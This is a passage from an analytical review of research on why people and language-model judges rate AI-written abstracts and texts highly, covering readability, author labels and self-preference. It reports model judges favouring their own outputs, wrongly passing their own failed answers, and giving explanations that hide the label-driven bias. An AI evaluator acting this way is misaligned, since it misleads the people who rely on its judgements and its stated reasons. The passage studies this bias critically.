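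The AI-written abstracts may have seemed easier to read partly because they left out details. One human-written abstract described 121 Chinese students learning English at a US university and credited earlier researchers for the questionnaire and the judgement task. Kimi's version mentioned 121 speakers of English as a second language at a US university and did not credit the earlier work. Kimi's version is quicker to read but less informative, much like the GPT-3.5 abstracts that Hwang and colleagues' assessors found most readable.

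Kimi's abstracts also repeated words more often than the human ones, but the DeepSeek papers in Li, Gu and colleagues' simulated conference had a more varied vocabulary than human papers. One model's readability scores therefore may not apply to others.

### Which text readers find easier

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, asked 254 native Czech speakers to compare pairs of Czech passages of about 100 words. The human passages came from a collection covering many kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, blogs and interviews. For each pair, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a text and paired its continuation with a later part of the original. Readers first chose the passage that was easier to read, then guessed which a human had written.

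Readers found GPT-4o's passage easier to read than the human one in about 70% of pairs. This is higher than the 61% preference for GPT-4's abstracts in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, but the result may not apply to abstracts. Transcribed speech can be awkward to read, and some of the human passages may have been hard to follow without the text between them and the opening. The model could also write about anything that suited the style, while an abstract has to report particular findings.

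Readers usually found the AI passage easier, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was human. About half of them were told the correct answer after each pair. The others, who were told only at the end, identified the human passage just 55% of the time. Their odds of guessing correctly were 7.9 times as high when they had found the human passage easier. These figures imply that they were right about 85% of the time when they found the human passage easier, but only about 43% of the time when they found the AI passage easier. These estimates are rough because the odds ratio also adjusts for other factors.

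Immediate feedback raised accuracy to 65% and weakened the link between ease and guessing "human", but it did not change which passages people found easier. This suggests that readers were responding to something in the text rather than just calling a passage readable because they thought a person had written it. If ease had depended only on that belief, the feedback group's judgements of which passages were easier should have changed as they learned to recognise AI writing.

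### What the formulas miss

A readability formula based on word and sentence length gives the same score if we shuffle the words within each sentence. The text becomes nonsense, but the number of words, sentences and syllables doesn't change. Ehara shows that most of the classic formulas are mathematically equivalent to a model in which each word is independent of the words around it. These formulas cannot detect whether a sentence follows from the previous one or whether a result appears before the question it answers.

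Hazra and colleagues cite research showing that people understand scientific prose better when sentences put familiar information early and new information at the end. They also mention the benefit of making the actor the subject and its action the verb. The experiment by Ryba and colleagues varied other features that the Flesch formulas do not count directly, such as acronyms, long strings of nouns, and words that signal the order of ideas. An unexplained acronym can even improve a text's score, since it is usually shorter than the phrase it replaces.

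These omissions matter in practice. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from the *Guardian*. Each of the 162 paragraphs had an original version and one simplified by language teachers, and each participant read only one of the two. If a formula measures reading ease well, simplification should help readers most on the paragraphs whose scores it improves most. The researchers judged how much it helped by how long people looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back.

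The six traditional formulas mostly predicted these changes poorly. Newer methods, including two commercial systems and several language models (GPT-5 among them), were no better. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it.

This could explain how a text can feel easy despite a low Flesch score. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be predictable, and readers may move through it quickly even when the words are long. But Gruteke Klein and colleagues also found that word length and word frequency predicted reading ease fairly well. Kimi's longer words therefore probably made its abstracts somewhat harder to read, and more predictable phrasing would have to outweigh that effect. That study used only news articles written by people, so the idea that predictable phrasing makes AI-written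 abstracts easier to read is still a guess. Recording readers' eye movements on the abstracts from Zou and colleagues would be a good way to check.

### The editing trial

Hazra and colleagues used 45 computer-science papers that leading conferences had published in 2024. GPT-4o extracted about 1,000 words from each paper, excluding the abstract, and used them to write a new abstract. The researchers recruited people with a background in computer science and gave them three abstracts each to edit for an imaginary conference. Some editors received the published abstracts and others received GPT-4o's. The researchers told about half of each group where the abstracts had come from.

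The 297 editors whose work the researchers analysed each earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. The researchers disabled copying from the editing page to discourage chatbot use. They measured the size of each edit as the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one.

| Abstract | Editors knew the source | Average edit (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
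|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| By GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| By GPT-4o | Yes | 210 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source of the abstracts changed GPT-4o's by about 65 fewer characters than the human ones. They also rated GPT-4o's abstracts more readable, at 73.0 out of 100 compared with 67.9. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's abstracts seemed closer to ready for submission.

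The difference in editing is only narrowly statistically significant (P = 0.038). The analysis seems to treat the three abstracts from each editor as independent, although some people edit heavily whatever they receive. If the sizes of one person's edits had a correlation of 0.3 (a guess), the P value would rise to about 0.10.

Editors with doctorates, by contrast, changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the peculiarities of AI prose, while less experienced ones take its fluency for quality. That fits the difference between trained writers and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' literary experiment. But if readability explains how much people edit, editors with doctorates should also have found GPT-4o's abstracts less readable. Hazra and colleagues report average readability only for all editors together,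 so we can't tell whether they did.

The link between readability and editing is also inconsistent. In one analysis, editors made much smaller changes to abstracts they found more readable (P < 0.001). Another analysis covered only GPT-4o's abstracts and adjusted for the editors' confidence and background. In that analysis, readability did not predict the size of the edits (P = 0.990). Editors who liked an abstract probably rated it as readable, felt confident about it and edited it less, so these influences are hard to separate.

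Interviews with six of the editors suggest that AI-written abstracts may seem easier to read because they have a clear structure, despite their heavy wording. All the groups wanted to make the abstracts easier to read, but people editing GPT-4o's abstracts mostly simplified the language, while people editing human abstracts reorganised them. The evidence is thin, though, because one editor of a GPT-4o abstract also wanted to reorganise it, and measurements of the edits show that people made GPT-4o's abstracts slightly more cohesive as well.

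#### The effect of telling editors the source

Telling editors that an abstract was human-written reduced the average edit from 310 to 248 characters (P = 0.045). Some editors may have been reluctant to rewrite the work of published researchers. For GPT-4o's abstracts, the average fell from 245 to 210 characters, but the decrease was not significant (P = 0.176).

Hazra and colleagues conclude that people edited AI-generated abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, but their averages show the reverse. GPT-4o's abstracts were also accepted more often when editors knew the source (77.3% compared with 70.6%, P = 0.081). The paper attributes this partly to the amount of editing, since larger edits went with a higher chance of acceptance. But if disclosure led to smaller edits, those edits should have lowered the acceptance rate. The increase could be due to better edits or to chance.

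Disclosure may also have affected perceived readability. Editors rated GPT-4o's abstracts as slightly less readable when they knew that AI had written them (P = 0.06). The text was the same, so if this effect is real, the ratings partly reflect what people believe about the author as well as the quality of the writing.

### Does readability explain the editors' confidence?

After editing each abstract, people used a slider to rate how likely they thought reviewers were to accept the original version and then the edited one. The paper describes the slider as running from 0 to 50. One of its graphs labels the scale from 0 to 100, but the payments support the smaller range, since each point was worth one cent and the maximum was 50 cents.

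Editors who did not know the source were more confident in their edited versions of GPT-4o's abstracts than in those of human-written ones. Hazra and colleagues argue that perceived readability mediated this difference. They compared the effect of receiving a GPT-4o abstract with and without readability in the statistical model.

| Model | Effect of GPT-4o on confidence | Effect of one point of readability |
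|---|---|---|
| Source only | 2.34 (P = 0.011) | – |
| Source and readability | 1.25 (P = 0.123) | 0.22 |
| Source, readability, gender and education | 2.24 (P = 0.024) | 0.19 |

GPT-4o's abstracts scored 5.07 points higher on readability, and each point went with an extra 0.22 points of confidence. The part of the effect that runs through readability is therefore

5.07 × 0.22 ≈ 1.1

which is almost exactly the amount by which the effect of GPT-4o fell when the researchers added readability (2.34 − 1.25 = 1.09).

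In a linear regression on a single set of data, the two quantities are always equal, whatever caused the pattern, so the match does not confirm that readability affects confidence. If editors' overall impression of each abstract determined both their confidence and their readability rating, the calculation would still give 1.1, even if readability had no effect on confidence.

Even if readability was a cause, it accounts for less than half of the difference in confidence (1.09 of 2.34 points, or 47%). According to the paper, the direct effect of the source largely disappears, but 1.25 points remain. The remaining effect is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.8, which includes the original 2.34. The estimate for readability is also imprecise. If all the ratings were independent, its contribution could range from about 0.2 to 2.0 points.

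The last row of the table fits the readability explanation less well. Once the model also includes gender and education, the effect of GPT-4o is 2.24, nearly as large as it was at the start. To interpret this, we would need the effect in a model with gender and education but without readability, which the paper doesn't give. If the readability gap was still 5.07 points, readability would contribute 5.07 × 0.19 ≈ 0.96 points to a total of about 3.2, or 30%. Under that assumption, the share explained by readability falls from 47% to 30% when the researchers add two routine controls, so the estimate is not very reliable.

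A deeper problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the source of the abstracts but not their readability. The source can therefore explain differences in readability and confidence, but the trial cannot show that readability caused the confidence. An abstract that explains the research well may be both easier to read and more likely to be accepted, so an editor would be right to feel confident about it.

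The order of the questions makes this worse. Editors rated readability last, after they had rewritten the abstract and stated their confidence twice. Someone who had just predicted that reviewers would accept an abstract might call it readable to be consistent. Asking about readability first would also have had a drawback, because *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* warns that asking people how easy something feels may influence their later judgements.

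Editors' confidence is also a poor measure of their preference. They predicted what reviewers would think of an abstract they had just improved, and did not say which of two abstracts they preferred. The payments also gave them a reason to exaggerate, because they earned more for high confidence if reviewers accepted the abstract and lost nothing if reviewers rejected it. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the bonus to reveal people's true beliefs.

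### What the reviewers' decisions add

If GPT-4o's fluent prose made editors overconfident, reviewers should have accepted its abstracts less often than editors expected. Without disclosure, reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited GPT-4o abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones. The difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 11 points below the human rate to 6 points above it.

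That range is too wide to show whether the editors were wrong. Their extra confidence of 2.34 points on a 50-point scale amounts to believing that GPT-4o's abstracts had about a 5-percentage-point better chance. The reviewers' decisions are compatible with that belief, but also with a clear disadvantage for GPT-4o's abstracts.

The 159 reviewers did not know the source of the edited abstracts, but their decisions are still weak evidence of a preference for AI writing. They judged GPT-4o's abstracts only after someone had edited them. They also saw each edited abstract next to the published one and answered whether it represented the same research fairly. An edited abstract was accepted if at least two of three reviewers scored it above 50 out of 100.

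AI writing cannot explain why the edited GPT-4o abstracts appeared to beat the originals more than 70% of the time, because edited versions of the human abstracts did just as well against the same originals. The wording of the question probably contributed to the high rate. A reviewer who thought an edited abstract did the research adequate justice might have chosen 70 to mean "yes", even though the scale defined scores above 50 as better than the original.

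Reviewers also earned a bonus if their score was within 10 points of the median of three reviewers' scores. This rewards careful reading but also guessing what others will say, which could hide differences of opinion about AI-written text.

### How much of the preference ease could explain

We can estimate how strongly readers would have to favour ease for it to produce the human preference for GPT-4's abstracts. Let *e* be the share of pairs in which a reader finds the AI-written abstract easier, and *q* the share in which the reader prefers whichever abstract is easier. If nothing else affects the choice, the preference rate is

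*r* = *eq* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)

In the Czech experiment, *e* was about 0.70. If *e* were the same for abstracts, readers would produce the 61% rate in Laurito and colleagues' experiment by choosing the easier abstract about 78% of the time. That is plausible, so ease could explain the whole preference.

The ratings in the editing trial suggest that perceived readability plays a smaller role. The difference of 5.07 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for the urologists' ratings, GPT-4o's abstract would seem easier to read in about 57% of pairs, so even readers who always chose the easier abstract would prefer the AI-written one less than 61% of the time.

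This second estimate is probably too low, because different people rated the human and AI-written abstracts. Some people rate more generously than others, which adds variation that would not exist if one reader compared the two abstracts directly. The models also differ, since Laurito and colleagues' readers saw abstracts by GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The 61% comes from only six readers, so a true preference rate of 57% is also quite possible.

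A better test would vary readability directly. Researchers could make an easier and a harder version of both the human-written and the AI-written abstract of each paper, check that all four report the same findings, and ask blind readers to choose between them. If ease of reading explains the preference for AI writing, the preference should disappear when the two abstracts are equally easy and reverse when the human one is easier. A separate group should rate how easy the versions are to read, so that being asked about ease doesn't influence anyone's choice.

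## How knowing or guessing the author changes the judgement

An evaluator's opinion of an abstract can depend on both the text and who the evaluator thinks wrote it. To separate these effects, researchers keep the text the same and change what they tell the evaluator about its author. In most of these experiments, both people and models rate a text lower when a label attributes it to AI, even if they rate AI-written text highly when it has no label.

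### Readers who knew the source and readers who guessed

All 69 readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used a language model, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. In each of three tasks, they rated one abstract in detail, then picked a favourite from the human-written, AI-written and AI-edited abstracts for the same paper. One group knew the source of each abstract, and the other guessed it.

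| True source | Guessed AI-written | Guessed human-written | Guessed AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human-written | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| AI-edited | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Readers guessed the author correctly 35 times out of 98 (36%), about as often as they would have by chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 AI-written abstracts and thought people had written 20 of them without AI help. They did better on AI-edited abstracts, mainly because they often guessed "AI-edited". They were still moderately confident, averaging about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

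Across both groups, readers chose the AI-edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27–28% of the time. The preference came from the informed readers, who chose the AI-edited version in 55% of their 107 tasks. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. The overall figures imply that they chose the AI-edited version about 34% of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance.

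The 21-percentage-point gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The P value would be about 0.002 if all the choices were independent, and about 0.01 assuming a correlation of 0.3 between choices by the same reader (a guess). The informed readers therefore seem to have liked knowing that a person had written the abstract and a model had polished it. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) cites similar research, in which people viewed content labelled "AI-assisted" more favourably than content labelled "AI-generated".

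Readers may approve of a text without approving of its author. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers who knew that a writer had used AI for editing credited the writer with less ownership of the work.

Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study chose AI-written and human-written abstracts about equally often, whereas Laurito and colleagues found a 61% preference for GPT-4's abstracts. However, half of the readers in the first study knew the source of the abstracts, and the AI-written ones came from a much weaker model than GPT-4.

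### Ratings of trust and clarity

Readers also rated the abstract they had studied closely, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the estimated average ratings.

| Abstract | Trust, source guessed | Trust, source known | Clarity, source guessed | Clarity, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |

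Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three kinds of abstract, including AI-written ones. But trust in the AI-written abstracts barely changed, with ratings of 0.51 and 0.54. Only the 0.54 rating differed significantly from neutral, which is not evidence that disclosure changed trust.

When readers knew the source, trust in the human-written abstracts rose by 0.40 points and in the AI-edited ones by 0.55. The AI-written abstracts gained least on trust and on the other four measures (clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness). They went from slightly more trusted than the human-written abstracts to slightly less trusted. This pattern would appear if disclosure raised ratings in general but an AI label lowered them. The paper does not test for this, and the groups were small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

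The general rise may come from the study's design. Akpinar and colleagues think uncertainty led readers to look for signs of AI instead of assessing the research, but the guessing group had also answered four questions about AI involvement just before the ratings. Someone who reads an abstract without thinking about AI may not behave like either group.

The study provides little evidence that believing an abstract was AI-written lowers its ratings. Readers rated abstracts they believed were AI-written slightly higher for trust (0.44 compared with 0.32) and clarity (0.59 compared with 0.53) than those they believed were human-written, but lower for engagement and conciseness. The researchers describe a bias towards writing that readers believed was human, but readers guessed "AI-written" only ten times, too few for a reliable comparison.

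Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, since a reader who likes an abstract may conclude that a person wrote it. The Czech readers in the earlier experiment similarly assumed that the easier passage was written by a person. One reader attributed an AI-written abstract to a well-educated researcher with a clear understanding of the problem.

#### What the small model limits

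All the AI text came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A weak model probably does worse at summarising a full paper than at rewording an abstract, because summarising is harder. An automatic measure of linguistic quality also scored the AI-written abstracts below the other two kinds. Readers might therefore prefer abstracts written by a stronger model, even without knowing the source.

The AI-edited abstracts were also the shortest, averaging 143 tokens (words or parts of words), against 175 for the AI-written and 189 for the human-written ones. Length and model quality complicate comparisons between the three versions. They matter less for comparing readers who knew the author with those who guessed, because both groups saw the same kinds of text.

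### Swapping the labels

Putting false labels on the texts is a stronger test. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), a Princeton University study, did this with 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage in the same style, and 556 people and 13 models then judged which version matched the style better.

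Each person was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Some saw no labels and no mention of AI, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. The models judged the passages under the same three conditions. The table gives the share of comparisons in which evaluators chose GPT-4's passage.

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
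|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Both groups favoured whichever passage had the human label, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for models as for people. Each of the 13 models shifted more than the average for people. The last column shows the effect of swapping the labels, so correct labels alone lowered the preference for GPT-4's passages by about 8 points among people and 20 among models.

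The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame could have caused some of the effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human", and found the same pattern. But they ran these checks only on models, so Queneau's reputation may still explain part of the effect on people.

In a second experiment, 14 models chose between passages by Queneau and passages written by the same 14 models. They chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% when the labels were correct and 65.7% when the labels were swapped. The label effect therefore isn't specific to GPT-4's writing.

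The models' reasons often changed with the labels. One exercise bans the letter "e", which GPT-4's passage used nine times. Models chose this passage in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when it had the human label. Some praised it for following the rule. Models are bad at checking individual letters, so they may have missed the mistakes and relied on the label. People, however, chose the passage less often when it had the human label (6 of 33 times compared with 12 of 31).

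These results may overstate the effect that labels would have on judgements of abstracts. Readers of literature may reasonably care who wrote it. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments from 2023 and 2024, with 27,000 participants, that found a persistent bias against creative writing that people know is AI-made. Clarity matters more in an abstract than in literature, and it was the criterion least affected by the labels in Haverals and Martin's study. When models discussed clarity under both sets of labels, they switched which passage they favoured on that criterion in 9% of cases, compared with 30% for following the rules of a style.

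### Liking the text and penalising the label

A model can prefer AI-written text and still penalise an AI label, because the first preference depends on the text and the second on the label. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Label Effects*. They took professionals' and GPT-4o's answers to health questions and labelled each answer as human or AI, sometimes falsely. Forty people without medical training rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 5.

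| Answer written by | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

GPT-4o's answers scored about 0.23 points higher than the professionals' answers, and labelling an answer as AI-written lowered its score by about 0.13 points. The label's effect was nearly the same for both kinds of answer. When the answers were correctly labelled, GPT-4o's still scored higher, at 3.78 to 3.67, because the advantage of the text was larger than the label penalty. The paper reports two conflicting sets of significance tests, but both effects are significant in each.

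All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated GPT-4o's answers as more trustworthy than the professionals' answers, and rated any answer as less trustworthy when it had the AI label.

We can use the Princeton results to estimate what labels would do to the preference for AI-written abstracts. Suppose that correct labels divide the odds of choosing the AI text by *k*, and swapped labels multiply them by *k*. If *r* is the preference rate without labels and *r*′ is the rate with correct labels, then

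*r*′ / (1 − *r*′) = (1 / *k*) × *r* / (1 − *r*)

The odds under swapped labels are *k*² times the odds under correct labels. Haverals and Martin report this ratio as 4.21 for models and 1.75 for people, so *k* is about 2.05 for models and 1.32 for people. The formula fits their data fairly well. For models, it predicts rates of 32% with correct labels and 67% with swapped ones, and the observed rates were 30% and 64%.

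Applied to Laurito and colleagues' abstracts, it gives the following rates.

| Evaluators and abstracts | No labels (observed) | Correct labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Models, GPT-4's abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| Models, abstracts by all five models | 61% | 43% |
| People, GPT-4's abstracts | 61% | 54% |

Correct author labels would weaken the models' strong preference for GPT-4's abstracts and reverse their weaker preference for AI-written abstracts in general. These are rough estimates, because the effect of labels was measured on literary passages, not scientific abstracts, and with different models.

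### How label effects vary

The label effect is much smaller in some other experiments. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 1,970 people rate one human-written news article, with or without a notice that AI tools had helped to create it. GPT-4o mini and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B rated the same article. The notice lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for both people and models. The notice mentioned only AI assistance, and each evaluator scored a single article, whereas the Princeton evaluators saw two contrasting labels side by side and had to choose.

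The best evidence for the newest models comes from *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), which asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score writing quality from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". On 90 AI-written texts, scores were 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI than when it named a person.

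On four documents that Popov had written without AI, an AI filename lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with a neutral or human filename. The effect also varied by document, and Claude's score for one of them changed by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename. The effect on an individual text can therefore be large even when the average effect is small, and the individual effect matters more to that text's author.

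Author labels may affect judgements less on some tasks than on others. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people were more easily misled by logical fallacies in comments labelled as human-written, while models' judgements stayed largely the same. A fallacy is an error regardless of who wrote it, whereas there is no fixed answer to how good an abstract is.

The effect of a label also depends on which AI it names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges of blog posts. It found that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False labels shifted the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points.

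A model may even score AI-labelled work higher if the label attributes the work to that same model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judge sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list. No model had written any of the text, so writing style could not affect the scores. The sets averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had picked them.

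### Style or declared identity

Laurito and colleagues did not tell the models who or what had written each abstract, so the models' preference for AI-written abstracts must have come from the text's style, its content or clues to its author.

The label experiments make it less likely that the models favoured the AI-written abstracts because they guessed that an AI wrote them. Models usually rate a text lower when told that another AI wrote it. If the models had recognised the abstracts as AI-written and reacted the same way, they should have chosen them less often, not more.

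Models in the abstract experiment chose their own text no more often than other models' text, so style or content is a simpler explanation for their preference than self-recognition. Chae and colleagues' results with a "your own" label suggest that models might reward writing they recognise as their own, but a model may react differently to an author it has recognised for itself than to one named in a label.

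The cause of the label penalty is less clear. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned it from human writing that criticises AI and from training that rewards agreement with human preferences, but they did not test either idea.

With AI reviewers, the two effects give authors an incentive to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it may lose them some or all of any advantage from the style. The reviewer's written reasons are unlikely to show that the disclosure affected its judgement. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The models favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as AI, but mentioned these labels in at most about 2% of their explanations. A more reliable check is to have the model review the same paper again with the disclosure removed.

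## Why model judges favour their own text and other models' text

An AI label usually lowers a model judge's opinion of a text, so the preference for AI-written abstracts probably comes from the text itself. There are four main explanations, and each makes different predictions. A judge may recognise its own writing and favour it. It may reward familiar text, meaning text it could easily have produced itself. Training on human ratings may have taught models both to write in a certain style and to reward it. Or the AI-written text may be better.

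| Explanation | Whose text the judge should favour | Whether people should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Its own | No |
| Familiarity | Its own most, then that of similar models | Only if the same text is also easy for people |
| Shared training | Any text in the style that raters rewarded | Yes, perhaps more weakly |
| Quality | The better text, whoever wrote it | Yes, if they can tell which is better |

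The explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may matter for different kinds of text.

### Self-preference in current models

The models of 2026 still favour their own text, at least when they answer medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst, without being told who had written them. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

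bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's number.

| Model | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Bias (positions) | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
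|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself above its rivals, but the other judges mostly agreed, so its high ranking of itself is weak evidence of bias.

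The judges also agreed a good deal about which models wrote the best answers. Even the two Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom. The average ranks of the best and worst models were 5.1 positions apart, about four times the average bias. This agreement could reflect real quality or a taste the judges share. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 positions. The doctors had not finished checking the rankings.

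The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names for 200 of the questions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, so the judges were not just rewarding answers written to fit those criteria.

These results seem to conflict with the abstract experiment, in which models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. The newer models could be different, but the task may matter more. A model's answer to a medical question contains its opinion about treatment, and the same model will tend to agree with that opinion when it acts as the judge. Żatuchin makes this point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models chose between retrieved and model-written passages when answering questions. The own-text premium in that experiment was 14.8 percentage points. An abstract reports the paper's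 findings, so it contains much less of the model's own opinion for the model to agree with as a judge.

### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B wrote their own summaries of the same articles. Each model then saw one of its summaries next to one by a person or another model. In one test it had to identify its own summary, and in another it had to choose the better one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

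GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and the other two models also did better than chance overall. The models most easily distinguished their own summaries from human ones, but Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the other models. All three preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

The researchers had no human ratings of quality but could still check whether quality explained the choices. If two models judged the same pairs by the same standard, the rates at which they chose their own summaries would add up to 100%. For example, if one chose its own 60% of the time, the other would choose its own 40% of the time. In the experiment the rates added up to more than 100%, so the models' standards must have differed in a way that favoured their own summaries.

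Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across versions of the models, self-preference increased roughly in line with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections. Judges chose the retrained models' summaries over the originals only 46% of the time on average, so better writing did not explain the change.

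The link between recognition and preference is real, but recognition may not cause preference. The training taught a model to pick its own summary from a pair, and the quality test used the same kind of pair. The model could have kept picking its own summary out of habit, without judging quality any differently. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated properties, such as length and the number of vowels, and found that the results fell on the same line. That doesn't rule out habit, since a model trained to pick longer text may do so whatever the question, and its recognition and preference scores would then move together. They acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation.

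#### A comparison with other models' mistakes

A judge can also pick its own inferior summary because it is bad at telling which summary is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from self-preference by taking cases where the judge's own answer was worse and replacing it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship.

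They reran the news-summary experiment with GPT-5 judging which summaries were better. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries an average probability of 49%, compared with about 67% for other models' losing summaries. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap, and the XSUM results were in the same direction. By this test, neither model favoured its own text. The evidence is limited because it relies on GPT-5's judgements and the first comparison covered only 59 of GPT-4's summaries.

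Roytburg and colleagues applied the same correction to three other earlier experiments. Across all four, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, although about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The larger Qwen2.5 models were among those that still favoured themselves. Most of the models studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the correction may remove less of the bias in newer ones.

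*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for self-recognition. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether answers met yes-or-no criteria, and for some tasks a program could check the verdicts. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

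For programming tasks, the ratio among the nine open models was 1.88 when the judge identified an answer as its own, and 0.72 when the judge did not recognise its own answer. We would expect this difference if recognition caused the bias, but it could also arise if judges identified answers as their own because they had rated them as correct.

Models may not be very good at recognising their own text. Żatuchin cites two studies, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Self-recognition probably contributes to self-preference in some settings, but it doesn't explain why a judge would favour a different model's text.

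### Familiarity and perplexity

Familiarity could make a judge favour its own text without recognising it. Researchers usually measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive part of a text likely. For a text of *T* tokens following a prompt *x*, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) )

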